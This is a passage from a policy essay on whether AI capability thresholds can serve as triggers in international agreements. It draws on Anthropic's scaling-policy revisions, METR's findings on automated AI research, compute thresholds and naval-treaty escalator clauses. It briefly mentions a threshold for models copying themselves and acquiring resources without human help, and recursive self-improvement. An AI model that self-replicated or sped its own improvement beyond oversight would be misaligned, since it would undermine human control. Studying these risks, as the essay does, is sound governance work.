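The simple model has no measurement errors, but every test of AI has some. Suppose an agreement requires a monthly test that has a 2% chance of wrongly showing that an AI system below the threshold has crossed it. Over five years, the chance that all 60 tests are correct is 0.98^60, or about 30%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70%.

They can reduce the risk of a false alarm by waiting for two positive results in a row. Two consecutive errors have a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500, which gives about a 2% chance of a false alarm over five years. Waiting for the second result delays the response by a month, during which a capability that doubles every six months grows by about 12%. That delay seems worth accepting, particularly when the response is automatic and expensive.

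The delay is a little longer if the test sometimes misses a real crossing. If the test detects a crossing 80% of the time, the parties would need an average of 1.25 tests to get one positive result and 2.8 to get two in a row, so requiring the second positive would add a month and a half. Testing more models raises the number of false alarms. With ten models below the threshold, there is about a 21% chance that at least one would get two false positives in a row within five years, so the parties might want a third test.

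All this assumes that each month's error is independent of the last, which is doubtful for AI. Some errors come from the way evaluators set up a test, and repeating the test the same way repeats the error. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes an example. On one of the games, no leading model got past the first level on the official leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. More tests on the official setup would presumably have shown the same low ability, so it would have been more useful to have a second team test the model with a different setup.

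*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual experts differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every six months, that is about seven months of progress. Governments could use METR's trend with some confidence to decide how often to meet, but two honest analysts could disagree by more than half a year about when a model reached a given horizon.

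Epoch's index has a similar margin. Its 90% range for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs from 159 to 166, a span of about five and a half months of progress at the usual rate. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch can now state the probability that one model is more capable than another. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, that probability is 72%. An agreement could use the same approach for its threshold, but the negotiators would have to decide how high a probability to require. Requiring 95% certainty would reduce false alarms but make the trigger slower.

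A single bad measurement is less likely to distort a scheduled review, because the reviewers can look at several tests and discount one that seems wrong. But they can also discount an accurate test by mistake, as WHO's critics would point out.

### Planning to renegotiate

Pre-agreed consequences require governments to know before the event what they will want. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the American political scientist Barbara Koremenos models governments that don't know. They expect to gain from an agreement but can't tell how the gains will be divided. A government that signs permanently might be stuck with a bad share, and fear of that could keep it from signing at all, even though every party would be better off with the agreement.

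The states in her model can sign for a limited time and renegotiate once they have seen how the agreement works. The end date protects a government from being stuck with a bad share for long, but it also means the states must negotiate again. Renegotiation is worth the effort when they are very uncertain at the start about how the gains will be divided. It is worth less when the results are noisy, since the parties then learn little from a few years of experience and might as well wait longer.

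Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy were among the countries that hesitated to promise this forever, because they couldn't foresee how it would affect their security or their nuclear industries. The treaty therefore had an initial term of 25 years from 1970, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. By 1995 they had learned enough to make it permanent.

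One renegotiation is enough if the uncertainty eventually goes away, but parties need a series of them if circumstances keep changing. From 1962, coffee-exporting and coffee-importing countries made a series of agreements, each lasting several years, so that they could divide the export quotas again as market shares changed. Circumstances in AI will probably keep changing too. Governments can't tell which countries' companies will lead in five years, or who would lose most from a limit on training, and by the time they found out, the answer might have changed.

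Short terms let governments correct an unfair bargain, which is Koremenos's concern, but they can also slow the response to AI. Each renegotiation takes time and may fail, as the talks over the krill rules did. If each new agreement takes 24 months to negotiate, a two-year term leaves the parties negotiating almost permanently. They could limit this problem by settling the safety measures in advance and renegotiating only the division of costs, though in practice governments tend to bargain over both at once.

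### If nobody knows where the danger starts

Governments could agree on a trigger more easily if they knew at what point AI became dangerous. Barrett and Dannenberg, who ran the pledge-and-review game in Magdeburg, tested how much such knowledge matters in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Ten players could together contribute up to 200 chips, some cheap and some expensive, to a common pool. In one version, they knew they would each lose €15 unless the group contributed at least 150. In another, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and they learned what it was only after contributing.

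Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold, but groups mostly failed when it was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference when the threshold was known.

The players' incentives explain this. As in the pledge-and-review game, an expensive chip was worth €1 and every contributed chip paid each player 5 cents. If the group was on course for exactly 150, a player who held back one expensive chip would save 95 cents and lose €15, so nobody had a reason to do it. But if the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowered the chance of a loss by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the player. With the 5-cent payment, the player got back 20 cents for giving up €1. All ten players together got back €2, so the group did better if everyone contributed, but each player did better by keeping the chip.

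A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. With these payoffs, contributing pays for itself when the range is less than about 16 chips wide. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width and found a similar dividing line in players' behavior. Players limited free riding when the range was narrow, but cooperation broke down when it was wide.

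The experiments suggest why a trigger that looks exact on paper might not produce cooperation, although ten students playing for a few euros are not governments, and a treaty can include penalties that the players didn't have. Negotiators can write a time horizon of 100 hours into an AI agreement, but governments won't know whether the danger begins at 50 hours or 5,000, or whether task length has much to do with it. Like the player with the €1 chip, a government that doubts the number has an incentive to let others slow down while its own companies continue.

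Better evidence about dangerous capabilities could narrow the range, but the 2014 results suggest that narrowing a very wide range slightly would barely change what governments do. Governments might achieve more by changing the payoffs, as the Montreal parties did with their trade bans. A government that would lose access to chips or markets by breaking the agreement has a reason to comply even if it thinks the threshold is in the wrong place.

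## Do AI capability thresholds work as triggers?

No international agreement yet ties a government's obligations to what an AI model can do. But AI companies have made promises tied to model capabilities since 2023, and their record is the best evidence on whether such a trigger can work when nobody is sure where the danger starts. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has the fullest record. It put one set of safeguards in place before anyone had shown that they were necessary, and later withdrew more demanding promises that it thought it couldn't keep alone.

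### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing on when

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on them in 2024. He argued that people could agree on a conditional promise, such as locking a model down if it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, even though they disagreed sharply about whether AI would become dangerous within a few years, much later or never. Someone who thought such a model would arrive soon could expect strong safeguards soon, while someone who thought it would never arrive would be agreeing to little more than testing.

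A ratchet doesn't offer this bargain. It applies whether or not the danger has appeared, so sceptics have good reason to refuse it.

The full promise also committed the developer to delay releasing the model or stop developing it if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Companies would later find this part hard to keep. Karnofsky suggested leaving a *buffer*, which means acting when tests show that a capability is near. A buffer helps when test scores are too low, since a model may do better with different prompts, more tools or extra training. Scores can also be too high if the model has memorised similar problems.

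When the primer appeared, sixteen companies had promised to write frameworks of this kind. By March 2026, Anthropic and eleven others had adopted one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund that the research institute GovAI published. California, New York and the European Union have built on the frameworks in their AI laws.

Karnofsky's argument addresses disagreement about when a capability will arrive, but it helps much less with disagreement about whether the capability has already arrived, which has turned out to be the harder problem.

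### Treaty proposals and incident triggers

In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a *conditional AI safety treaty*. Its members would set a threshold for training compute, and any model above it would need audits of the model, the developer's information security and how the developer is run. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable.

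The pause in this design depends on a judged trigger, and the officials deciding whether to pull it would know that a pause would halt a project worth billions of dollars. WHO's experts faced similar pressure over Ebola.

An *incident trigger* takes effect only after something goes wrong. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to warn others if radiation from a nuclear accident could cross its borders. California adopted a comparable rule for AI in 2025. Large developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the United States has also taken steps to set up an AI incident hotline with China (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). All these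 arrangements begin with a notification and leave governments to decide how to respond.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested a stronger consequence in 2023, which they called *coordinated pausing*. If a company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the company pauses some of its work and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. They all resume only once they have adequate precautions in place. One of the main obstacles is antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back products. Governments could remove that obstacle by requiring the pause.

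An incident is easier to recognise than a capability, and a serious one makes governments more willing to act. But someone still has to establish that AI caused it, which may be hard in cases such as a cyberattack. A trigger that requires an incident also comes too late if the first serious one is a catastrophe. Incident triggers therefore make more sense as an addition to capability tests than as a replacement.

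### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposed a different kind of trigger at the end of November 2026, in an outline for American legislation. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A company that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

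Nobody would have to prove that the new model was dangerous, because the company knows when it finished training and the consequence is the same each time. Outside evaluators could test the model during the wait, which would be comfortably longer than the one or two weeks METR takes to measure a time horizon.

The word "significantly" is the weak point because new models often beat the record on Epoch's index by only a point or two, and a company could argue that no single gain of that size was significant.

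The delay would also be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates it using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Even if a wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every small improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same forecasting model and get a similar result for superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

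Amodei had written earlier in the autumn that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If these projections are right, the agency would have to make the wait much longer to gain that much time. The projections all use the same model of how AI speeds up research, so they aren't independent evidence, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) reproduces the commitment, which covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and calls it hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock put its effect at 37 days. Lifland thinks the wait is too short but useful as practice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

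### Anthropic's thresholds from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that reached a given capability would need the matching level of protection. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them.

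One short-lived early threshold concerned a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Reaching it would have automatically required the ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to more tests and faster preparation, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level first chosen, didn't call for such strong protection. In Kamin's terms, the company replaced an automatic adjustment with an alarm bell.

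The same revision required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was still far enough below a threshold. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as if it might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because its best tests kept changing. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

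In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company hadn't established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but said it could no longer rule this out. In one of its trials, people planning how to obtain a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as those who had only the internet. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and tighter security against theft of the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

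Anthropic's activation is the best example so far of a capability trigger working. The company acted on an uncertain test result and accepted the burden early, much as the Independent Panel had wanted WHO to do in health emergencies.

But eight days before the activation, Anthropic had also narrowed what ASL-3 security required. The original wording excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state from the threats Anthropic had to guard against. The revision extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which lists every revision, defends the change by arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters. That reasoning may well be sound, but the company that had to meet the standard was able to relax it shortly before it took effect.

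### Why Anthropic dropped the implied pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It kept its existing safeguards but removed the language that implied a pause. It also turned much of what it had promised to do at higher thresholds into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic, led the revision and explained that it had turned out to be hard to tell when a model had crossed a capability threshold. By then Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was clearly low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time it ended.

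The old policy had also given everyone involved a reason to conclude that the model fell just short of a high threshold, because declaring it crossed would have obliged the company to adopt very costly protections or even stop work. The 2019 Ebola committee had the same problem, even without commercial pressure.

Karnofsky's other reason was that no company could meet some of the requirements alone. The think tank RAND grades AI security by the attackers it can withstand. Level 4 would stop theft by most state-backed attackers. Karnofsky said that Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states, isn't currently possible. A company that stopped work until it reached such a level would fall behind competitors that didn't try, and Anthropic argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace.

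Critics were not persuaded. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but saw the pause as the point of the policy. One recalled employees describing the policy more than a dozen times as tying the company to the mast. This critic argued that if the company can rewrite a promise whenever keeping it becomes a burden, it never made a commitment. Others noted that Anthropic's leaders stood to become very rich when it went public, and that Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, shared that interest.

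Karnofsky replied that earlier writing on if-then commitments had always aimed at regulation and had mentioned escape clauses. That is partly right. The primer did discuss such clauses, and Anthropic's policy had one in a footnote. Williams and Freund think this clause made all the policy's promises conditional in principle, but they also write that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding and didn't correct them.

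Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to favour it on balance. They think Anthropic was never likely to pause, and that admitting this is better than keeping a promise nobody expects it to honour. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. But they think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added openness.

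I find the incentive argument the most convincing of Karnofsky's reasons, but it doesn't require the response Anthropic chose. If a company can't be trusted to declare a threshold crossed because the consequences are burdensome, it could reduce the burden or let somebody else decide. Anthropic mostly did the first. It has since given outside reviewers a larger role, but its chief executive and a senior official still have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic's policy didn't require the company to change anything as a result.

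### What a binding agreement would change

A binding agreement among states would deal with the fear of falling behind if it covered every country with a leading developer. A company that stopped at a threshold would know that its competitors had to stop there too. The agreement would also prevent any company from rewriting the rules alone. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, changing a threshold in six of those revisions.

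Some of the revisions, however, corrected real mistakes, such as the threshold for self-copying. The krill commission's members have not managed to change their figure since 1991, and a capability threshold fixed in a treaty's text could prove just as hard to change. Negotiators could avoid this by defining the danger in the treaty and letting a technical body update the tests, much as the Montreal parties tighten limits without ratifying them again.

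Under a treaty, it would still be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, because biology tests would be no more informative. The incentive not to declare a crossing would remain too, though it would move from the company to its government. A country with several leading developers would have the most to lose from declaring one and probably the best information. Governments would also need some way to verify each other's compliance, which is harder between rivals than between allies.

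If a treaty required Level 5 security for a capability and no developer could provide it, every developer would have to stop until one could. Some supporters of a treaty want that outcome, but governments that foresaw it might insist on a weaker standard before signing.

Commentators agree more about who should apply the thresholds than about what the thresholds should measure. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must defend the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. Amodei wants the US government to have the power to block risky releases and training through a well-defined process. Lifland, who criticises much else in Amodei's plan, supports this power but expects disputed judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid them.

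### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company has changed the threshold's definition four times since.

| Date | What would reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and one that dramatically speeds up progress |
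| February 2026 | One level: a model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same idea, with a revised test for it |
| July 2026 | As in April, but the overall pace of progress must rise; AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere doesn't count |

Under the July wording, the company can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automated research plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the doubling.

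Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, which together equal a ninefold increase in compute. At twice the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The baseline must be the faster of two rates: the rate the company would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest rate it has recorded without such help over at least three generations of models.

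Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

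METR's larger investigation took eleven weeks and looked at the company's progress up to October. Its staff studied internal test scores and training data and interviewed about 15 employees, but didn't use the unreleased models. METR's main estimate is that the pace of progress doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

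By a rough calculation, whether the company has reached the threshold depends on the policy's wording. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would have progressed at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Its actual pace just reaches the threshold of 2 when compared with the old pace, but is only 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times the pace without AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers can disagree in good faith, and the uncertainty in the measurements is much larger than the gap between 1.7 and 2.

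On 9 November the company wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, probably hadn't met the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's website.

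The word "expect" had let the trigger fire sooner. Test scores show that research has sped up only after the work that produced the models is finished, and Anthropic had admitted a week earlier that it had missed such an acceleration in the past. The Colorado agreement also relies on a forecast. But anyone can read the Bureau of Reclamation's forecasts and check them against the lake's level in January, whereas Anthropic hasn't disclosed which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but couldn't publish them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

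Meeting the threshold did not oblige the company to slow down. The policy commits it to do ambitious security research, record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, and systematically check how its models behave. It must also get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and report on all this, subject to outside review. The policy sets no deadlines for any of this. The tougher items in the same row, including security at roughly RAND's Level 4 and a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals, are recommendations for the industry.

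The 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic announced twenty days later, was a separate voluntary step. A six-week delay to a training run was another. Lifland expects that delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Supporters of the February revision can point out that Anthropic declared a threshold met on uncertain evidence once the consequence had become bearable, which is consistent with the incentive argument. But this is a single case with other explanations. The company was about to sell shares and could be sued for misleading investors, and METR had published its findings five days before. The declaration also shows the drawback of a milder consequence, since a trigger that leads mostly to more research and reporting does little about the acceleration it detects.

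Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to apply their capability thresholds loosely. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, they will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. If a model stays below the threshold but is obviously dangerous, they will act as though it had crossed. This might produce better decisions in individual cases, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement between states, because other governments couldn't tell an honest exception from an excuse.

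### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A threshold based on training compute avoids most of these arguments. For a typical language model, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of words or word fragments it is trained on. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes about two arithmetic operations to process a fragment and another four to learn from it. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, which required about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while a US order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Llama 3.1 was therefore above the EU threshold but below the US one, which could be determined without testing the model.

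Compute thresholds become outdated as developers get more ability out of the same compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that trend continued for two years, or three halvings, a developer could have matched Llama 3.1 in mid-2026 with about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the European threshold. A model can also improve with no further training, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ARC-AGI-3.

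Governments could lower the compute threshold every year to keep up with more efficient training, but it would cover more small developers and university groups each time. If they left it unchanged, they would gradually lose track of capable models trained with little compute. Either way, somebody has to judge from time to time what a given amount of compute can do, which requires the tests that the threshold was meant to avoid.

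Some critics of capability thresholds would rather limit compute directly. Lifland wants governments to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, instead of blocking models that reach a stated capability without matching safeguards. A cap slows development without requiring agreement that a particular model is dangerous, but its political prospects are unclear. Karnofsky has seen some interest among governments in making companies report large training runs, but almost none in limiting their size.

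For an agreement that relies on thresholds, the conditional treaty's order seems right to me, in which a compute threshold triggers an audit and the audit's findings can trigger a pause. Compute is an easy way to select models for audit, and an outdated number does less harm if it leads only to an audit. A threshold set too low would then waste some of the auditors' time, whereas one that triggered a pause directly would stop harmless projects. Judging a model by what it does takes more work, but auditors would have to do it for only a few dozen models instead of thousands. They would still miss a dangerous model trained with very little compute, so the treaty would need another way to trigger an audit, such as an incident report or a request from a member government.

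## When should obligations loosen?

A treaty that lets auditors start a pause must also specify how the pause ends. Governments will want to know this before they sign, because a restriction with no way to end it looks permanent to a country that expects large gains from AI.

Parties to an agreement might loosen an obligation because the danger has fallen, because safeguards have improved, or because countries outside the agreement are ignoring its limits. Each reason requires different evidence and justifies a different kind of loosening.

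Suppose an agreement restricts models that could help someone make a dangerous virus. If health agencies learned to produce and distribute a new vaccine within weeks, such a model would be less dangerous whoever built it, and the parties could relax the rule for everybody. The agencies would be better than AI companies at judging whether vaccines could be delivered that quickly. If one developer found a way to stop its own model from helping people make viruses, testers would have to check that developer's safeguards, and the parties should relax the rule only for developers that pass.

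If a rival country outside the agreement trains models above the limit, nothing has become safer, and the danger has probably grown. The parties may still want to keep up, but that justifies loosening the limit only as far as they need to match the rival, and only until it joins the agreement. A clause that allowed loosening whenever "circumstances change" would let a government cite a foreign rival as a reason to drop unrelated protections.

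### Finke's plan to set the conditions later

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that researchers who propose limits on AI have written little about how the limits would end. Finke imagines that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the compute used to train a model. Some other countries, with weaker but still significant AI programmes, have stayed out. No party can switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement is a damaged reputation. The parties would loosen the agreement by raising the cap in steps, and a high enough cap would effectively end it.

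Finke looked for precedents in arms control treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and in the Paris and ozone agreements. None of them has a condition for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Instead, they have time limits and withdrawal rights. Several arms treaties let a party withdraw if it cites "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests and gives three to twelve months' notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't accept that it has left.

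Finke then grades possible conditions for loosening on four criteria. *Accuracy* means the condition holds only when the risk has really been dealt with, even if companies try to game it. *Verifiability* means everyone can tell whether the condition holds. *Sovereignty* means a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind. *Precedent* means similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

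| Condition for loosening | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
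| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grade for incidents seems too high. A cap that works prevents anyone from building the most dangerous models, so a few quiet years would be weak evidence of what those models would do without the cap. Finke makes much the same objection and adds that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. The condition would also need a severity threshold, because one public database recorded 370 incidents in 2025.

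Only "progress in preparedness" gets a high grade for accuracy. It covers AI safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, job losses and other shocks. Experts don't yet agree on how much progress would be enough, so Finke recommends leaving the question to a new organisation. The cap would apply from the start, and the organisation would have five years to propose conditions for raising it. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

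Finke borrowed this structure from the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they restricted any chemicals. Finke improves on the original by restricting first and studying afterwards, because AI develops too quickly to go unrestricted during the research. But five years is a long time to study, since the Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention after only two.

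The plan is weakest if the parties disagree. They would also have to agree on an extension, so a government that wanted to end the cap could reject both the conditions and the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. The krill commission's rule for spreading the catch lapsed in much the same way. Finke suggests that a subset of the parties could decide, but the United States and China would each presumably insist on being included.

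A safer default would keep the cap in force until the parties agreed on conditions, as with the krill commission's overall ceiling. Any government that liked the cap could then block its relaxation. The others would give up some sovereignty, but they could still withdraw. This default would also address a problem that Finke sees in plain time limits and that the five-year term has too. If companies know when a cap will probably end, they can prepare for much larger training runs and concentrate their lobbying on that date.

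The four months' notice comes from a scenario in which an outside country has enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A party that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free of the cap just as the data centre was ready, but if it took two months to detect the construction, the outside country could start training two months before the party was free. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove how the chips had been used and enforce agreed rules. Such chips might stop a departing member from exceeding the cap at all, but Finke doesn't assume anybody has them.

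For the first five years, then, a party that found the cap too strict would have to comply or withdraw. Countries in the naval treaties of the 1930s had a third option.

### The escalator clauses in the naval treaties

The London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936, which Finke's survey omits, let members exceed a limit in response to an outsider without leaving the treaty. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy would not accept those limits. Article 21, the escalator clause, therefore let any of the three parties exceed a limit if it judged that an outsider's new ships threatened its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase. In 1936 Britain used the clause to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap.

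By March 1936, Japan had given notice to end the 1922 Washington treaty, which limited battleships, and had walked out of talks on a successor. The United States, Britain and France signed one that month anyway. It kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships and lowered the limit on their guns from 16 inches to 14. Nobody knew whether Japan would respect either limit. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, the democracies lacked the solid evidence needed to accuse another power of cheating, so they hedged with an escalator clause.

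Under the treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the 14-inch gun limit would go back up to 16 inches if any signatory of the Washington treaty failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, the limit rose, and the Americans switched their new battleships to 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its *King George V* class under the stricter limit and was left with them because changing them would have delayed the ships.

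If an outsider built a battleship over the tonnage limit, each party could exceed the limit as far as it judged its security required, but first had to notify the others and consult them on keeping the increase small. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building such ships. Japan declined to provide any information, and they treated this as grounds for loosening the limit. On 30 June they signed a protocol that raised it to 45,000 tons. The protocol took effect the same day, and Italy joined in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

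They had guessed right about Japan but underestimated it. In November 1937, Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

The clause still kept the parties to a common limit, which a bare right to withdraw could not have done. The Americans and the British therefore had less reason to start racing each other. The British government told the UK Parliament (1938) that 45,000 tons was more than it had wanted but the lowest figure all could agree on, and that for the time being it would build nothing over 40,000. The treaty also provided for talks on lowering the limits again before a conference planned for 1941, but war broke out first.

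Negotiators of an AI agreement could follow the three governments and treat a refusal to answer as grounds for loosening limits. Proof of a secret training run may be as hard to get as plans of the *Yamato*, and a clause that required proof would reward secrecy. However, the parties to an AI agreement would have to respond faster. The naval powers set a new limit less than five months after asking their question. That was tolerable because the *Yamato* took about four years to build, but a rival in AI could finish a data centre within five months.

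### How Anthropic's policy treats competitors

Anthropic has had a version of the escalator clause since 2023 and has rewritten it twice. *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* allowed a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, which AI could help to stop. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

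The second version set a much lower bar for loosening. By May 2025, a footnote let Anthropic reduce its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total danger. In return, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

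Any developer can use that reasoning. If ten companies pose similar risks, each can say its own contribution is small, and all ten can loosen their commitments. Williams and Freund also think keeping a strict promise with this escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its contribution was small even when it wasn't. The naval clauses were tighter in one respect, because a country that wanted bigger ships had to tell the others how much bigger and why. Anthropic's footnote put no limit on how far the company could loosen its commitments.

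The February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the implied pause, also reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from a lower level and promises more only in certain circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.4* (2026), lists three:

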